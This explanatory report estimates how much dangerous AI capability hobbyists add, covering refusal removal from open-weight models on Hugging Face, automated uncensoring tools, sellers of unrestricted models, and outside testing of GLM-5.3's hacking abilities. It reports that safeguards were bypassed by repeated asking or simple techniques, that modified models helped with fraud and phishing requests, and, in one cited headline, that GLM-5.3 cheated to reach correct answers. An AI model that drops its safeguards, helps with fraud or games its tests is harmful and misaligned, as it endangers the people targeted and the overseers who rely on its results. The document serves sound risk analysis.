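# How much dangerous AI capability comes from hobbyists and independent tinkerers

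## What is being counted: hobbyists, capability and uplift

Large companies make the leading artificial intelligence (AI) models, but many people outside any company, university or government body also work on AI models. Some alter published models to stop them refusing requests. Others look for wordings that get past the safeguards of commercial chatbots, or repackage models to run on a home computer. The debate also includes amateur biologists, who work in garages and community laboratories, because AI might help someone without formal training make something dangerous.

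Estimates of how much danger hobbyists and independent tinkerers add depend partly on evidence and partly on what is counted. Capability and access are easy to confuse. A model's capability is what it can do when nothing restricts it, and access is whether a given person can use that capability. Someone who removes the refusals from a company's model may greatly widen access without adding any capability.

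### How developers build a model and where the safeguards go

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how strongly each unit in a network affects the next. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time when the model's output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, divides the work into stages. Developers first gather and clean the data. In pre-training, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers fine-tune the base model, which means training it further on a small set of chosen examples, and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Models learn to refuse dangerous requests mostly during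 post-training. Finally, the developer builds the model into a product and may add further safeguards, such as a classifier, a separate system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous.

Refusal training comes after pre-training because a model has to be able to recognise a dangerous request before it can learn to decline one. This means the model already has the underlying knowledge when it learns to refuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training and that developers struggle to remove it afterwards. Filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training data has had mixed results. Some teams have reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology this way, but another found one version of the technique ineffective on gpt-oss,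 a model whose weights OpenAI published.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures how little information it can take to adapt a trained model to a task. The measure is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on the task when it can use the model's weights. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one picture, was enough. Reaching the best scores with a model that had only been pre-trained typically took megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training cut that by several factors of ten. The tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so the result does not measure what it takes to remove refusals, but it makes it less surprising that removing them can be a small job.

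Post-training also makes models more capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes reinforcement learning at the AI company Anthropic as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, as well as to be harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing part of recent capability gains to post-training. Someone who removes the refusals from a finished model gets those gains along with the knowledge from pre-training.

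### What publishing the weights changes

A closed model runs only on services that its developer controls or has authorised, so the developer can watch for misuse, ban accounts, fix faults or withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o that outside testers had found excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss, because people download that model and run their own copies. They put downloads of the larger version at over 3 million a month.

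Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, run it privately, change it and share the result. They can leave out classifiers and other external filters, so the only safeguard left is the refusal training inside the weights. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that this training is often easy to reverse, and its testers mostly did not need to reverse it. One of the two models they tested, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a hacking task, and they got past that by asking again a few times. Researchers who worked with the security group FAR.AI defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026).

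The same properties also give publication its benefits. Researchers can study a model closely, speakers of minority languages can adapt it, and a hospital can use it without sending records to another company. But the developer can no longer recall the model. A hosting platform can delete a harmful version, which deters casual users, though copies survive elsewhere. A model may also pass through several people, often in different countries, who each modify or repackage it. Casper and colleagues observe that this makes it harder to say who is accountable for harm.

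### What it costs to make a model and to change one

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the cost of the most expensive training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that, at cloud rental prices, training costs had multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2016.

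A rough calculation lands in the same place. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, turn computation into money like this:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations to train, according to Kaplan's article, as cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. That many operations would cost about $225 million on the chip that Denain and Wu assume, which has a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, if it ran at 25 percent of peak and cost $2 an hour. Both values are within Denain and Wu's ranges.

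That figure covers only the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final training of models it released. The rest went to experiments, generated data and other research. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million over a year, also mostly on things other than final runs. Anyone who starts from published weights benefits from those experiments without paying for them.

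Smaller models cost far less to train. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of training a mid-sized open model at $2.75 million. Pre-training and its extensions took about 47 days, and post-training took about 9. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a total cost of about €500,000 for another open model. Pre-training used roughly 235,000 of its 250,000 chip-hours. Post-training used about 4,000, which cost about €8,000 at the rate the developers assumed. Refusal training can account for only part of that €8,000.

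Changing an existing model costs even less. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned its large V3 model on the outputs of a stronger one for about $10,000, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At the low end, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports costs of $17.42 and $37.95 for fine-tuning a small commercial model on two ordinary sets of instructions. Those models were fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service and scored as less harmful than the original, probably because OpenAI had built safety measures into the service. People who fine-tune a model on their own machine don't go through such a service.

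Training a leading model costs between 10,000 and 10 million times as much as fine-tuning an existing one. A private individual can easily afford to fine-tune a model but can't afford to train a leading one. Training a modest model from scratch costs about as much as a house or a small factory, which a well-funded group could afford. Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, narrows the gap somewhat, and some researchers have obtained highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples. But they needed a stronger model to copy from and an existing model to train.

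### The people called hobbyists

An independent here means a person or informal group acting outside any company, university or government body, whether for interest, reputation or gain. An institution has staff, funds and someone accountable for its work. "Hobbyist" covers at least five kinds of people, some of whom fit this division better than others.

An amateur who modifies or repackages models fairly clearly counts as an independent. So does an unpaid security researcher who looks for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards without changing the model. Accepting a bounty for a reported flaw doesn't change this, since independents may work for gain, but if a developer contracts the same person to test its model, the work counts as the developer's. Volunteer groups start as independents but can become institutions. A few strangers who share a chat server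 and some code are an informal group, and they become an institution once they register a charity and hire staff. A group that trains models on computers lent by a company is borderline long before it takes those steps.

Small firms that sell access to uncensored models, which have been altered to refuse nothing, are the hardest to classify. They count as institutions under the definition, but a firm may be one person with a website and a payment account. They are best treated as a borderline case, separate from unpaid amateurs, because they have customers and a business that a regulator or payment company can act against. A lone offender who uses AI to commit a crime is also an independent, but usually contributes nothing to the technology.

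Whether work counts as a hobbyist's depends on the capacity in which the person did it and whose money and machines they used, not on their job title. A laboratory employee may publish a modified model at the weekend, and academic papers can mix the categories. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), for example, lists "Independent" among its authors' affiliations, next to several universities.

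These people's activities also fall into three categories: creating a capability, widening access to it, and using it for harm. Pre-training creates capability, while removing refusals, publishing a jailbreak or shrinking a model to fit a laptop widens access. Using the result to commit fraud falls into the third category. The first two categories can overlap because fine-tuning can add harmful skills as well as remove safeguards. Classifying such a case requires comparing what the model could do before and after fine-tuning.

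### Uplift, with a worked example

The usual measure of how much difference AI makes is uplift, although developers and governments use the word inconsistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* finds one research body applying it to any gain in human performance, AISI tying it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI using it for improvement from one model version to the next. A narrower definition serves better for judging individual contributions:

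uplift = P(success with the AI system) − P(success with the best alternative the person would otherwise have used)

The second term causes most of the disputes. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) defined the "marginal risk" of open models as the risk they add beyond closed models or older tools such as web search, and found that most past studies of misuse did not assess it clearly. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's pre-release study of gpt-oss, compared it with existing open-weight models and with a version of OpenAI's o3 model that did not refuse requests. A new model will look less dangerous when compared with a strong existing model than with a search engine. Both comparisons are legitimate, but comparing each new model only with the one before it can hide a large total increase. If each of five releases adds 1 percentage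 point to a success rate that began at 5 percent, each increase looks negligible, but together they double the rate to 10 percent.

Suppose that 100 people attempt some harmful task under each of three conditions. All the figures in the table are invented.

| What the 100 people use | Successes if the ordinary model often helps | Successes if the ordinary model refuses everyone |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine | 5 | 5 |
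| An ordinary open-weight model | 8 | 5 |
| An uncensored version of that model | 9 | 9 |

In the middle column, the uncensored version gives an uplift of 4 percentage points over the search engine. The original model already provides 3 of those points, so the modifier adds 1. Comparing the uncensored model only with a search engine could lead a reader to credit the modifier with all 4, which would overstate the modifier's contribution fourfold.

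Credit is harder to assign in the right-hand column. There the ordinary model helps no one, but without it the modifier would have nothing to uncensor, so all 4 points need both the developer and the modifier. Removing either one removes all 4 points, so adding the two losses gives 8, twice the actual effect. The Shapley value from game theory splits the credit evenly here, by averaging over the orders in which the two might have arrived. One could also divide the credit by money spent, which would leave the modifier with almost none, or assign it all to whoever deliberately removed the safeguard. No division is uniquely right. One can still say what would have happened without a given person, as long as the answers aren't added up as if they were shares.

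That answer can also be zero. If a second modifier would have published an equivalent version the next day, removing the first changes very little, even though modifiers as a group remain necessary. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of models with disabled safeguards already circulate, so a single modifier will often matter less than the practice of modifying models. Few real models refuse everyone, and AISI's experience of asking DeepSeek V4-Pro again suggests that many cases fall between the two columns.

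Such differences are hard to measure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, describes the common design, in which one group has AI and a control group has only the internet. But search engines now include AI, and members of the control group can use a commercial chatbot after hours, either of which would tend to shrink the measured uplift. Trials also need many participants. A trial would need more than 600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the invented 4-point difference at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. For the modifier's 1-point difference, 8 percent against 9, it would need about 12,000 in each group. A small trial that finds no significant uplift therefore cannot rule out a modest one.

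Uplift is not harm, either. It is a chance of success among people who try, and the harm depends also on how many try and what follows when they succeed. For any case, then, there are five things to establish:

1. Who made the underlying capability?
2. What did independents add, in capability or in access?
3. What uplift did anyone measure, and against what alternative?
4. What harm does the public record show?
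5. Who could have intervened, and at what point?

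## Uncensored language models on Hugging Face

In spring 2023 Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft software engineer, put four altered chatbots on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Other developers had made the originals, largely by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model. Hartford's versions declined far fewer requests than the originals. After many people asked how he had done it, he explained and defended the work in *Uncensored Models*. He told 404 Media, for its article *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, that "the information is already in the base model", and he didn't claim to have taught the models anything dangerous.

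Institutional funding followed within months, when the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced grants in August 2023 for open-source AI developers, including Hartford. *Supporting the Open Source AI Community* (Bornstein and Radovanovic, 2023) listed "removing censorship from LLM outputs" among the kinds of work the firm valued (an LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI behind chatbots). Hartford said the firm paid for the computing behind his next family of models but had no control over the project, which makes him a borderline case of an independent developer. The new models still showed some caution. When a 404 Media reporter asked one of them about suicide, it gave a warning and a helpline number, and answered the question only when the reporter insisted.

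Academic research published in 2024 underlies the technique that is now common for removing refusals, and a tool released in late 2025 automated it.

### Producers and redistributors

The most detailed count of what grew out of such releases is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by 10a Labs, an AI security company. The company searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used 55 search terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and checked everything published by 15 prolific accounts. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 classified 30 percent as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 repackaged copies, a few hundred blends of several models, and some sets of harmful training data.

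Producers remove the refusals from a model, and redistributors compress the altered model so that it runs on an ordinary computer. Compression stores each weight with less precision, which shrinks a model with 8 billion weights from about 16 gigabytes in the usual format to about 4 in a common compressed one. The two groups are mostly different people. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers and at least 1,011 redistributors, and only 24 percent of the producers also redistributed. It saw no sign that the groups coordinate. The largest redistributor takes requests from the public and converts the requested models with a partly automated process.

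Most producers (61 percent) published a single model, though 22 accounts made 31 percent of the originals. Copying is much more concentrated. Three redistributors made 52 percent of the copies, and the largest alone made 36 percent. The third-largest is a student who claims to belong to the largest redistributor's team, so the two may be one operation that made 40 percent of the copies. Fewer than 400 of the student's more than 26,000 conversions are of uncensored models.

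10a Labs argues that redistribution makes uncensored models hard to get rid of, because copies stay available under other accounts and on other sites after an original disappears. This is convincing for popular models but less clear for the rest, because the number of copies varies widely around the average of 2.4 per original. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, more than nine per model. Without that producer, the average falls to about 1.9, so many models may not have been copied at all.

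### What automation changed

In the 22 months before the automated tool came out, producers released about 89 original models a month. In the four and a half months afterwards, they released about 338 a month, and the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. About half of the people who used the tool published only one model, compared with 69 to 75 percent of those who relied on fine-tuning. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said in WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) that work that was once a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory now takes internet access and a laptop that costs about $400.

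The tool probably doesn't explain the whole rise. It accounted for 54 percent of new originals in early 2026, or roughly 180 a month at the new rate. That leaves about 155 a month from everything else, well above the old total of 89. Some of those 155 may also have been made with the tool, since 21 percent of all originals have no information about how their makers altered them.

It is also unclear whether more models led to more use. 10a Labs searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that run on an uncensored model or recommend one. Programmers created about 30 of these a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. But growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before the tool existed and at about the time it became easy to install a compressed model with one command. Hartford's later family of models powers 30 percent of the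 applications, mainly because the most popular installation service offers it by default. This evidence suggests that making one uncensored model convenient increases use more than publishing hundreds of others. But the data end about four months after the tool's release, so a delayed effect remains possible.

10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malicious software or producing content that depends on the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 75 percent as ambiguous. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37 percent, followed by security tools and document-processing tools at 16 percent each. Only nine applications were built specifically to generate malicious software.

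The 25 percent figure comes from a single pass by an AI classifier. No human checked a sample, and 10a Labs did not measure how often the classifier was wrong. The last part of the definition is also broad. The label describes what an application is for, not what people have done with it. Many of these projects may have hardly any users. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) in total, an average of about seven each.

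### Who made the underlying models

Nearly all the capability in these models came from companies. 10a Labs traced 57 percent of the uncensored models and copies to Western developers and 38 percent to Chinese ones. Meta, Google and the French company Mistral account for 84 percent of the Western group, and Alibaba's Qwen models for 80 percent of the Chinese group. By these figures, the four companies supplied the original models for a little over three quarters of the total.

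The share of new uploads based on Chinese models rose from 1 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025, and has stayed near half since. 10a Labs attributes the rise to availability, because Qwen models are popular and easy to get, and modifiers work with whatever is popular. The largest redistributors handle both Chinese and Western models.

Modifiers also favour small models. About 41 percent of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop or a gaming computer. Most models labelled "uncensored" on Hugging Face are therefore much less capable than the best open-weight models, though modifiers have also altered some of the largest, including GLM-5.3.

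### Testing what the modification does

A model's label is only its maker's claim, so it has to be tested. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tested 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests, on topics such as fraud, election disinformation and evading regulations. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0 percent of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2 percent. These figures come from the version published in October 2025. 10a Labs quotes a lower figure for the modified models, 74.1 percent, from a preprint posted the month before.

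GPT-5 did the grading here as well, but Sokhansanj checked it by grading 300 of the answers by hand. GPT-5 agreed with the hand grades on whether the model had complied in 99.7 percent of cases. Another model that Sokhansanj tried as a grader agreed only 68.3 percent of the time, which shows how much an unchecked grader can affect the results.

Compliance rose most on the most worrying requests, those for harmful instructions such as how to design phishing messages, where it went from about zero to more than 75 percent. It rose least on requests for biased or stereotyped content. Model size made no consistent difference, and a model with 14 billion weights ranked sixth, ahead of many larger ones. Removing the refusals did little visible damage to the models. About 3 percent of the modified models' answers were errors or nonsense, compared with none of the unmodified models' answers.

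The five unmodified models were not matched one by one with the modified ones, so the gap in compliance partly reflects which models Sokhansanj chose. One of the five complied with 39 percent of the requests, and the other four average about 14 percent. Nearly all the requests were plain questions with no attempt at a jailbreak. A user willing to rephrase or repeat a request would get more out of an ordinary model than the 19.2 percent average suggests, as AISI found with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The result is good evidence that modification widens access, but it doesn't measure uplift, because the grading recorded whether a model answered, even partially, and not whether the answer would have helped anyone commit fraud.

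### Why the counts do not measure users or harm

Published counts of uncensored models differ severalfold, mostly because researchers counted different things. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, began with 17,104 candidates found by searching for the names of mainstream models and for 15 terms, some of them sexual. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which many harmless models also use. WYSU reported the number of models Hugging Face listed under the name of the common technique, which was ten times the 2024 number. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted models with any of three labels.

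| Source | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Candidates from a broad search, 2025 | 17,104 |
| Sokhansanj | Entries with matching names, tags or descriptions, to September 2025 | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | Original uncensored models, January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Repackaged copies, same period | 8,164 |
| WYSU | Models under the name of the common technique, spring 2026 | Over 6,000 |
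| Stokel-Walker | Models with one of three labels, July 2026 | Over 6,500 |

A count of entries measures how much people upload. If one person alters a model and ten others upload compressed copies, the count rises by eleven, although there is only one altered model and perhaps nobody uses it. The count also misses modified models that have innocuous names or were never uploaded.

Download counts track use more closely, but they mislead too. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user. Someone who rents a fresh cloud computer for each session may download the same model a hundred times, while a company can download it once and serve thousands of customers. Sokhansanj found 43.1 million downloads across all 8,608 entries, though nearly a tenth had no figures. For comparison, one popular unmodified Qwen model had 38.4 million.

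Five of the 1,303 accounts were responsible for just over 60 percent of the downloads, according to the study's detailed results, although its abstract says the top 5 percent of accounts. The largest account, with 21.5 percent of all downloads, was also the largest redistributor in 10a Labs' study, which supports the view that redistributors matter. Sokhansanj also found evidence against that view, since compressed models made up 47.5 percent of the entries but only 10.1 percent of the downloads. The two findings are hard to reconcile, partly because Sokhansanj had to infer compression from labels, which are often missing.

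Even a perfect count of users would not show what they do with the models, because nobody else sees what people ask a model on their own computer. A novelist's download looks the same as a fraudster's. The evidence of use is anecdotal, such as people on social media who say they make pornography with these models and, more seriously, a few posts by extremists and would-be scammers.

### The producers' reasons and the critics' answers

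Hartford accepted that refusals make sense for a public chatbot and that bomb-making instructions are not worth spreading, but he complained that refusal training also blocks legitimate work. Novels contain murderers and torturers, and a model that won't write about cruelty is a poor assistant for many kinds of fiction. Erotic role-play and curiosity about how a bomb works are both legal. The training material for these early chatbots did contain some silly refusals. In one example that Hartford reproduced, the user sets a word puzzle about a spy hiding the message "meet me tonight" in a list of quotations, and the answer is a refusal on the ground that espionage is illegal.

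Hartford also argued that users should decide how a model behaves: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." Most of these chatbots had learned from ChatGPT's answers and so picked up OpenAI's choices, which he thought reflected American culture and progressive politics. He wanted Christians, Muslims, Democrats and Republicans each to have their own model, and argued that this requires a version without built-in rules, to which each group can add its own.

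The developer of the automated tool, who calls safety training "censorship", makes a similar argument. In the WYSU interview, the developer compared AI models to search engines, said that criminal use is a consequence of their being tools, and objected that a handful of companies now decide what is acceptable. The developer also argued that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, their power will become permanent. Privacy is another attraction. Some professional uses are also hard to dispute. Schwartz mentioned cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium in Nebraska, said that police might use a modified model to simulate a terrorist attack.

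Critics mostly accept these uses but object to giving the models to everyone. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the collection on Hugging Face is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He conceded that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but saw a difference between that and offering finished models to everyone. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, said that open-weight models are now nearly as good as the leading closed ones, so removing the safeguards exposes much more than it did in 2023. Hunter worried most about the tone. Some of the modified models respond to a violent plan with cheerful praise, which could push an isolated person closer to carrying it out. Search engines don't do that, which is probably the best reply to the comparison with search.

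Hartford's argument for letting each group add its own rules works for organisations. He told 404 Media that he didn't oppose alignment (the training that makes a model follow rules) but wanted whoever runs the service to control it, so that a Catholic charity and an abortion provider could each choose their own rules. But someone who runs the model alone at home is both the service and the user, so any rules are optional. The argument from fiction justifies a model that will write a murder scene, but the models that Sokhansanj tested had also become willing to help with fraud. A model that refused only requests like those for help with fraud would answer most of the producers' complaints, though not the argument from ownership, which doesn't depend on what the user asks.

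One of the researchers behind the 2024 work told Stokel-Walker that they felt "a bit torn". Hartford asked GPT-4 to write a reply to his own post and published it as *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. He found merit in both arguments but judged his own the stronger.

### Where hobby work becomes a business

Venice, a company that sells private access to AI models, shows how closely hobbyists and businesses now work together. It commissioned Hartford, who started as a hobbyist, to make an uncensored version of a Mistral model, which came out in July 2025. The model's capability came from Mistral, and Hartford removed the refusals. According to 10a Labs, volunteers then released 73 repackaged copies, and 77 GitHub projects use either the model or Venice's service. Venice also sells a model that someone altered with the automated tool.

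Access to these models is cheap. OpenRouter's *Venice* (2025), a listing on a marketplace for AI models, gives the price as $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.90 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). OpenRouter's announcement, *New Privacy-Focused Provider Drop*, advertises a refusal rate of 2.2 percent, against 71 percent for Anthropic's Claude. These refusal rates are marketing figures that depend entirely on which requests the seller chose, so they can't be compared with Sokhansanj's.

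Venice is no longer small. 中财网's *隐私AI平台Venice融资6500万 估值10亿成独角兽* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, says that Venice raised $65 million at a valuation of $1 billion and has annual revenue above $70 million. It also reports 3 million active users but only about 850,000 unique visitors, which makes the user figure doubtful. The revenue covers more than 200 models, including ordinary ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it doesn't show how much people pay for uncensored access. Venice promotes both privacy and treating users as adults.

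Hosted access to uncensored models was still rare in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter. In August 2026 a start-up went further than Venice and made the lack of refusals its main product. It sells a modified version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, for attacking computer systems in security tests and for testing AI agents. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), from a Taiwanese business outlet, describes the product as aimed at developers frustrated by the cautious safeguards on leading models such as Anthropic's Fable 5. The start-up's own page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, also lists content moderation teams, researchers and defence contractors as customers. By October it had a cheaper version. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*,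 called the timing the worst possible, because researchers had that week disclosed two major flaws in the programming language behind about seven in ten websites. Wright was describing a risk, and nobody has linked the product to an attack.

Critics find selling uncensored models harder to excuse than making them as a hobby. 商傳媒 quotes the investor Ejaaz Amahadeen, who fears a grey market for companies that want a jailbroken model. It also quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who was shocked that American companies could sell dangerous capabilities without any oversight.

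A company that runs the model for its customers keeps some of the control that is lost when people download it. Even this start-up blocks text about child sexual abuse and self-harm, and it can close an account. But like Venice, it advertises that by default it doesn't store what customers type, and without those records it would struggle to find out which customer had misused the service.

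## GLM-5.3, a laboratory's model with its safeguards removed

The start-up modified GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in August 2026, and sells the modified version for attack testing. GLM-5.3 is useful for studying where the danger in an uncensored model comes from, because it is far more capable than the small models most modifiers work with and several institutions have tested it. Their results suggest that nearly all the danger was already in the model Z.ai released. The official version already helped with hacking, so removing its refusals probably added little.

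### Where the hacking skill came from

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. That base model has about 700 billion weights. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai attributes all of the newer model's gains to more reinforcement learning and to artificial environments built for post-training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that this training included practice at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use.

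Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It came third, behind those two, on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a vulnerability into an exploit, or code that attacks it. Z.ai also says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws in real software, including the core of the Linux operating system, and that it considers over 1,000 of them serious.

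The company said the release would help defenders. It delayed the weights for two weeks while selected partners tested the model, but acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights once they were released. The company's models have helped defenders in practice. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after leading American models declined to help.

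Versions of GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed were circulating online by the end of September, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Decoder.

### What outside testers found

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Five months later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared Z.ai's model with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 produced working browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. If the two models were equally good and each attempt independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large roughly half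 the time.

A success rate of about one in eight may be enough for an attacker, who may need only one working exploit and loses little money on failed attempts. Le Fil IA says that GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version, built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, without altering the model. The same techniques failed on Claude models with their safeguards on.

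Anthropic has an interest in these results because it competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, a business that a free model of similar strength threatens. It also designed the tests and chose which of its own models to compare. The finding about Claude's safeguards deserves more caution than the finding about GLM-5.3's abilities, because testers outside Anthropic have also found those abilities to be strong.

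One of them is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI isn't a wholly neutral judge, because the US government is a rival of China's, but Japan's AI Safety Institute reached a compatible result. It found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

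The security company Irregular tested the official version on 13 simulated attacks modelled on real incidents. Each required the model to choose a route into a network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once. This was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

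In a separate test, Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code memorized from training contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model repeatedly reproduced memorized code even when told not to. Closed models rely on memory too, so this doesn't necessarily change the ranking, but tests on public code may overstate how well any of these models would find flaws in unfamiliar software. Memorization could also have raised Z.ai's CyberGym score.

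### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In July 2026, before GLM-5.3 came out, AISI tried to measure how long defenders have before a dangerous ability becomes available to everyone. A single model's score doesn't show this. For each open-weight model, AISI looked for the earlier closed model that performed about equally well and counted the months between their releases.

It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates). AISI considered 18 of the tasks suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 8 suitable only for someone with at least ten years of it, and the rest somewhere in between. Each model had five attempts at each task.

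The second kind was the cyber range, a simulated company network with deliberate weaknesses. The best known has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older. On the range, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. AISI therefore reported a gap of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. That range understates how far DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged on the cyber range, where it fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for hacking.

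AISI gives less weight to the ranges because it has few of them. When a model stalls halfway, AISI also can't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or couldn't keep a long job going. More importantly, the ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alerts. A model that gets through one could be much less successful against a well-defended company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

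The cheaper models were also much cheaper to run than the gap in skill might suggest. AISI estimated these costs from the developers' advertised prices:

| Model | One full run on the range |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 | About $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times. The extra attempts would help with tasks the model completes only occasionally, but not with steps it can never complete. Even on tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

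In a newer test, CAISI (2026) and AISI evaluated Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, with its weights due to follow that month. On the 32-step range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

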